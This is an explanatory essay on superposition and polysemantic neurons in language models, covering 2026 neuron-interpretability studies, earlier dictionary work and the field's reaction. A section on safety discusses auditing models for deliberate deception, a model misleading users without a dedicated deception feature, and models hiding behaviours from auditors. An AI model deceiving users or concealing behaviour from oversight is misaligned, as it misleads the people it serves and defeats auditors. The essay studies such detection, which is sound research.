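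Counting poles separately can also hide mixing. Suppose a neuron has positive activations for tax law and negative ones for birdsong. Both poles would count as clean, although the neuron responds to two unrelated concepts. A layer of n such neurons could represent 2n features, with each pair stored in opposite directions, as in the 2022 toy model. The estimate for poles is therefore compatible with a mild form of superposition, whose extent depends on how often a neuron's two poles are unrelated.

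In November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more detailed study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%.

The 2.9% rise in loss looks larger when converted to computing power, as Bushnaq did for dictionaries. If, for instance, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by 11%, we would expect a 2.9% rise from using a little over half as much. So the strong activations account for most of the model's performance, but the weak ones aren't simply noise.

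To find out what the strong activations do, the researchers traced which earlier neurons caused them and how later neurons used them. They then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Modes are a better guide than a person's sense of which texts look related, because they depend on how the model processes the texts. They also show that a neuron with more than one role can still be understood.

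AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- With only a description, a judge model could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
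- Text written from the descriptions excited neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

Distinguishing a neuron's passages from random text is easy, since a description as loose as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from most other text. OpenAI's test was much harder because it required predicting an activation for every token, so the 95% and the 1.7% don't measure the same thing. The simulation is more difficult than the comparison with random text, and more convincing. But it covers only strong activations, so it can't rule out a second meaning that excites the neuron less. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

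### What a neuron adds to the stream

In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so they interpreted this vector and checked how many concepts it contributed.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in response to a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. "John" correctly completes both prompts. Judged by what activates it, the neuron mixes computer security with the New Testament. An automated description of when it activates did not mention John.

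This neuron also shows why the sign of the activation matters. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

where g and u are two weighted sums of its input. The first acts as a gate, because SiLU(g) is large only when g is clearly positive. If g is 3 and u is −2, the activation is about 2.86 × (−2) = −5.7, so the neuron adds −5.7 times its vector w. The neuron's gate is open only when its activations are negative, so what it adds is −w. Someone who interpreted w itself would have the direction backwards.

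InceptionV1 would have to separate a mixture of cats and cars in a later layer, but the language model doesn't have to separate the two Johns if it only has to produce the name. Whether unrelated triggers cause difficulty therefore depends on whether later layers have to tell them apart.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make a model recall a fact incorrectly, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons that are each fairly easy to interpret.

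The 1% figure doesn't contradict the results on compound words. Those experiments recorded which phrases made a neuron fire, not what it then added to the stream. A neuron that fires for both "prime factors" and "International Coven" might add something useful in both cases, or something that other neurons have to cancel in one of them. The figure also covers only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time. Since w and −w can have different meanings, a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another without counting towards the 1%.

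In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work without further training or labelled examples. Neurons chosen to detect harmful text generally did so better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. Dictionaries also tend to be worse than trained probes at detection and, unlike neurons, have to be trained separately first.

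### More neurons per token in larger models

The sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. This study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model had to keep on each token. In the four families of dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

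| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

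The study also finds that Goodfire's own model is fairly sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they also kept all of a shared expert that works on every token. Counting the shared expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

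The router may also make neurons look more selective. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, so they may respond to few kinds of token partly because they receive few kinds. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with k-means instead of the router in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

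These numbers don't show that neurons mix concepts, because a larger model may draw on more knowledge for each token, and each of the 286,000 neurons in Gemma 3 could have one clear job. But nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand why a model chose one word. The circuits of about 200 neurons were far smaller because they explained only the preference for one verb form over another, with everything else held at its average. Researchers with a narrow question may therefore find neurons manageable, even if they can't fully explain a single token.

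### Rare inputs and public doubts

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the results from Goodfire depend heavily on which texts the researchers used. One purpose of mechanistic interpretability is to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, so a good explanation should also work on inputs unlike the usual ones. The post suggests trying gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks.

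This objection matters because superposition predicts the most mixing among rare features, and an average over ordinary text gives them little weight. If 100 texts had equal loss and a change doubled the loss on only one of them, the average would rise by 1%. The warning about rare features in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also applies here, since a random sample of text may not contain the input that reveals a neuron's other meaning.

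The old and new ratings have also not been compared directly. The 90% estimate was made on a far larger model than the 2023 ratings, with different tools and a more lenient treatment of weak activations. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the estimate. The most informative study would repeat the blind design of 2023 on a current model, with neurons and dictionary latents mixed together, to show whether dictionaries still have the advantage they had then.

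Several researchers doubted that Cammarata's essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford thought it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay makes the field look more advanced than it is, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) presents Nanda as disputing the claim, which is stronger than his remark in *Media Monitor*.

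These comments date from October, before Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap published their studies. Most of them concern how much readable neurons would advance the field, and the critics and Cammarata disagree less about this than the headlines suggest. Cammarata has said that some people took the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Even with a description of every neuron, researchers would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them interact.

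### Compression in the stream but not in the neurons

Even if every neuron has a single meaning, a model still has to fit what its neurons compute into the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a typical transformer compresses features in the stream but not in its MLP neurons. The argument applies to well-trained models at or close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

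One of Linsefors's reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, which was the main difficulty in the earlier work with Bushnaq on circuits that share a network. A model could try to correct the resulting errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, for example, each computing layer needs another layer to correct its errors, whose neurons could otherwise compute something new.

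The stream also has a much greater need for compression. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 112 neurons for every dimension of its stream.

Linsefors also cites a result from VPD, a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into simpler components. VPD found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas computation in superposition should produce more. This result is relevant because it concerns what the weights compute, not just which texts activate a neuron. But the count would be too low if VPD missed rare computations or merged several into one.

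This position fits most of the 2026 results, including the rarity of neurons that add two unrelated concepts at once. It also fits the toy network's failure to compute in superposition when trained on squared error, although the network succeeded with a different loss.

The compound-word neurons are harder to reconcile with it. These MLP neurons fire for many unrelated phrases, and together they can identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. But they come from early layers of small models, while the audits by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations in much larger ones. Other phrases can also excite these neurons more strongly than "social security" does, so an audit that ignores weaker activations could miss the ones that together identify the phrase. Researchers could look for such combinations in the early layers of a current model, then disrupt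 one without changing each neuron's strongest activations. If the model stopped recognising the phrase, it would be using superposition among its neurons, even if each neuron seemed to represent a single concept when examined alone.

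## Why the finding was treated as a leap

Few interpretability tools in use in late 2026 work with neurons. According to Shone and Dunlap, most rely on learned features, on directions in the residual stream, or on a separate model that describes activations in ordinary language. Researchers had left neurons behind largely because of an argument that took shape between 2020 and 2023:

1. To understand a network, researchers have to split it into parts that they can understand one at a time.
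2. Neurons are the natural parts, but most of them seem to make no sense one at a time.
3. Superposition explains why, and implies that the network has better parts.
4. Mathematicians already know how to find parts of this kind.

Superposition seemed to matter far beyond a few odd neurons because, if all of this is right, the main obstacle to understanding neural networks is a technical problem with a known type of solution.

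### How well the argument holds up

It is hard to dispute that explaining a whole network requires breaking it into parts. Elhage and colleagues write that parts let people reason about a model without "fitting the whole thing in our heads". Sharkey and colleagues similarly describe reverse engineering as breaking a network up, proposing what each piece does and testing the proposals. But their review also describes an approach that starts from a concept and looks for whatever in the network represents it. A probe for harmful requests works this way, and can be useful to someone who knows nothing about the rest of the model.

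Researchers need meaningful parts to understand a network, but the network may not have any. Nobody expects to find them in SHA-256, a function that cryptographers designed to scramble data. A neural network, however, learns from a world in which trees, cars and other things keep recurring, and its internals may reflect that order. This is a good reason to look for meaningful parts, but it doesn't show where in the network they would be.

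Sharkey and colleagues connect the choice of neurons to a precedent in biology, the "Neuron Doctrine", which holds that the single neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. Neuroscientists later found mixed neurons in brains too. In transformers, attention heads were no easier to interpret than neurons. But poor tools can make a neuron look meaningless, and the 2026 studies suggest that this explains a good deal of the earlier failure.

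Mixed neurons were one reason for giving up on individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap list two others: representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Even if someone had refuted superposition in 2023, neurons might not have looked like a promising place to start.

Superposition offered a hopeful explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated things. If activations are sums of many fixed directions, those directions are the network's parts, and the neurons look mixed only because of how the network stores them. That conclusion follows from superposition, but there are other possible explanations. If the features are just rotated relative to the neurons, they are still better parts than the neurons, but there are no more of them than there are neurons, so a dictionary eight times as wide as the layer is the wrong tool. If neurons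 grow by recursive generalization, as Cammarata believes, they may already be the right parts.

Even where there is superposition, the directions may not each mean something on their own. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* uses the term "monosemanticity assumption" for the claim that they do, and argues that much of the work on sparse autoencoders makes this assumption in practice, in addition to assuming linearity and superposition.

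The mathematics already existed in sparse coding, which Elhage and colleagues considered probably the most natural way to state the problem. But its guarantees depend on conditions that nobody has verified for a real network. An autoencoder produces a dictionary whether or not the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that current decomposition methods "lack solid theoretical foundations".

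### The safety argument

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Testing can't provide that confidence because it covers only the inputs someone has tried. A complete list of the model's features might provide it, because researchers could then make statements about all of them.

The simplest such statement would be that the model has no feature for deception. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the wrong thing to hope for, since any model that represents the world well has to represent its unpleasant parts. They suggest claiming instead that no deception feature takes part in particular circuits. If a complete list of features contained 40 that concern deception, they may fire harmlessly when the model reads a novel about a swindler. Researchers would want to check that none of them feeds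 into the circuits that determine what the model tells its users.

The list has to be complete for this to work. One example is enough to show that a model sometimes deceives, but researchers can't show that it never does if even 1% of the features are missing. In 2020, early readers of *Zoom In* had similarly worried that researchers might explain 95% of a network's weights and miss something like deception in the other 5%. Some replied that anything so important was unlikely to end up in the unexplained part unless the model was actively hiding it. With a complete list, researchers wouldn't have to rely on that guess, and they could also find dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

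Superposition makes it hard to list the features. Without it, researchers could go through a layer's neurons one by one. In a space without neurons, they could find one meaningful direction, remove it from the activations and search what is left, since removing one of several perpendicular directions leaves the others intact. This fails when directions overlap. In the pentagon from the toy model, removing the direction (1, 0) leaves a single dimension, in which the other four features have values of 0.951, 0.588, −0.588 and −0.951, so a weak activation of the second feature looks the same as a strong activation of the third.

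Conversely, if researchers had a complete list of feature directions, they could use compressed sensing to turn the activations, with high probability, into those of a larger network without superposition. Elhage and colleagues therefore call any method that lists all the features a "solution to superposition".

They describe such a list as a significant step towards ruling out bad behaviour. The argument supports about that much, because a model could mislead people without using any feature for deception. For example, it might say something false by combining a feature for what the user hopes to hear with features for writing fluent prose. Ruling that out requires understanding the circuits, which interference weights make hard to read even when the features are known.

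The account would also have to hold for every input. A model may look free of superposition on a narrow range of texts, but Elhage and colleagues warned that understanding it one such range at a time probably wouldn't support claims about safety, which must also cover unusual inputs.

### Three routes

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to get a complete list of a model's features: train models without superposition, find the directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two. They thought all three would work on toy models but looked very difficult for large language models.

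Superposition is easy to remove from a toy model by penalizing the total size of the hidden activations, which makes the network drop its less important features. But this raises the loss, and a language model with a vast number of rare features would presumably perform much worse without superposition. It might need several times as many neurons to do equally well.

The real limit on a model is computing power, and a network doesn't have to run all its neurons on every token. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of tokens because of cats and on another 1% because of cars. If a model used computing power only on neurons that fire, two separate neurons would need no more of it than the mixed one, and they wouldn't interfere with each other. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this by skipping whole blocks of neurons on each token, so Elhage and colleagues expected them to have less superposition than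 dense models. Cammarata reports that the two kinds of model look roughly similar in how many of their neurons have one main job. This doesn't support the prediction, but if superposition among neurons is rare in both kinds, there would be little difference to find.

The second route is to leave the model unchanged and look for an overcomplete basis, a set of more directions than the space has dimensions. This is attractive because it can't harm the model's performance. Anthropic took this route with its sparse autoencoders of 2023 and 2024.

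Hybrid approaches would reduce superposition during training and then decode what remains. Elhage and colleagues argued that a small reduction should barely raise the loss, because training settles on the amount of superposition with the lowest loss, where the slope of the loss curve is zero. If the loss rises with the square of the reduction, for example, removing a tenth of the superposition raises the loss only a hundredth as much as removing all of it.

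Olah and his collaborators were also encouraged by the abrupt changes in their toy models. If superposition disappears entirely under some conditions, researchers willing to accept a worse model should be able to eliminate it, not just reduce it. Even a poor model without superposition would be useful, because it could give them the list of features they lack when they study ordinary models.

None of the three routes involved looking harder at the neurons of ordinary models. That made sense if superposition was the right diagnosis.

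### How people received the idea

Early readers of *Zoom In* in 2020 were enthusiastic mainly because it made specific, testable claims that other people could build a field on. Superposition was a small part of that essay, but by early 2023 it had become the central problem. In a talk dated 26 February 2023, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said superposition increasingly seemed to be the question on which the field's impact on safety would "rise or fall".

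Olah's tone changed after Bricken and colleagues published their dictionary for a one-layer model in October 2023. An article on AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, quotes him as "now very optimistic" about superposition, which he called "primarily an engineering problem — hard, but less fundamental risk". But the article also noted that the new units were only claimed to be more interpretable, and that some researchers, such as Ryan Greenblatt, doubted that sparse autoencoders would be much use.

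The engineering problem was the size of the dictionary. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes an estimate by Bricken and colleagues for a layer of 10,000 neurons. A dictionary 100 times as wide would have a million latents, each with 10,000 weights for reading the layer and 10,000 for writing to it, or about 20 billion parameters. Because many features are rare, training the dictionary might also require a large part of the original model's training text. Bricken and colleagues thought it plausible that the dictionary would cost more than the model, but considered it an advantage that leading AI companies are good at problems of this sort.

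Olah was right that the method could scale, since Anthropic applied it to a commercial model within a year. But several remaining problems, such as feature absorption, weren't problems of scale.

By late 2023 the idea had spread to Alexander's post, subtitled "Inside every AI is a bigger AI, trying to get out". The post presents the pentagon as a five-neuron AI that two real neurons simulate, and describes Anthropic as having dissected one of these simulated AIs. Its best example is a latent for God, which makes the next token more likely to be "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla". An automatic description of the neuron that contributes most to this latent mentions accented Latin characters and HTML tags. Alexander suspected that this description was close to random, because one probably can't understand an AI neuron by neuron.

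Alexander cautions in the post that a friend told him not to expect pentagons in GPT-4, and he jokes about believing surprising claims in a "hype-filled field". Elhage and colleagues had offered the idea that large models simulate larger ones as a hypothesis, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Still, a reader of the post could easily think they had shown it to be true.

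Anthropic's researchers also had doubts. In a January 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where they publish their work, they wrote that they kept finding interpretable features but had no clear evidence that these were the true features, or all of them. They left open whether there was evidence for a "strong superposition hypothesis" or whether features were just a useful abstraction.

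Researchers moved away from neurons despite these doubts. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that the field has "increasingly shifted towards alternative units of analysis" because neurons are often polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues, who regret the shift, give the same reason.

### Did the field leave neurons too early?

The case against the field's choice has grown stronger since October 2026. Arora and colleagues had already described superposition for word vectors in 2016. The evidence that it explained mixed neurons in real networks seemed new, and it consisted of a few striking examples, a single circuit and experiments on toy models. People then treated superposition as the established explanation for networks in which nobody had demonstrated it. The AISafety.info article, for instance, states that experiments had ruled out a shared property behind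 the cat-and-car neuron, but Cammarata now sees one, a V shape.

Cammarata also objects to the method. A researcher who believes that a network is hopelessly tangled trains a second network to approximate it and studies that instead. If the belief is wrong, this approach is roundabout and makes the mistake hard to discover, because few people are still looking at the neurons. The low scores for neurons in 2023 must have seemed to confirm that there was nothing to find in them. Linsefors, who does expect this kind of compression in the residual stream, goes further in one respect and doubts that superposition is a useful concept in practice.

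Some of the criticism comes from people who helped develop the idea. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*. Tom McGrath co-wrote the study by Tigges and colleagues, and his exact solution of the smallest toy model appeared alongside the 2022 paper.

Researchers had reasonable grounds for turning from neurons to dictionaries. They had tried to read the neurons of language models and mostly failed with the tools of the time, while dictionary latents did far better in a blind comparison. Nobody in 2023 had the AI agents that Tigges and colleagues used to experiment on neurons and describe them. The work on dictionaries was also worthwhile if, as Anthropic's team finds, they help people notice what a model is doing. It is harder to defend how few researchers kept working on neurons as a check.

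The other defence is that readable neurons don't remove superposition from the rest of the model. In August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic argued that even a perfect set of features would leave interference in the weights between them. Their argument applies equally if those features turn out to be neurons.

Neither Olah nor his co-authors on the 2022 paper seem to have answered Cammarata publicly by early December 2026. Anthropic's October interpretability update has a single item, about an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers, and doesn't mention the essay. The closest thing to a response from the company is work by Shone and Dunlap in its fellowship programme. They examined the old objections to neurons one by one and found them weaker than people had thought.

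The essay caused the kind of excitement that superposition once did. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Goodfire's technical paper on language models came out three weeks later.
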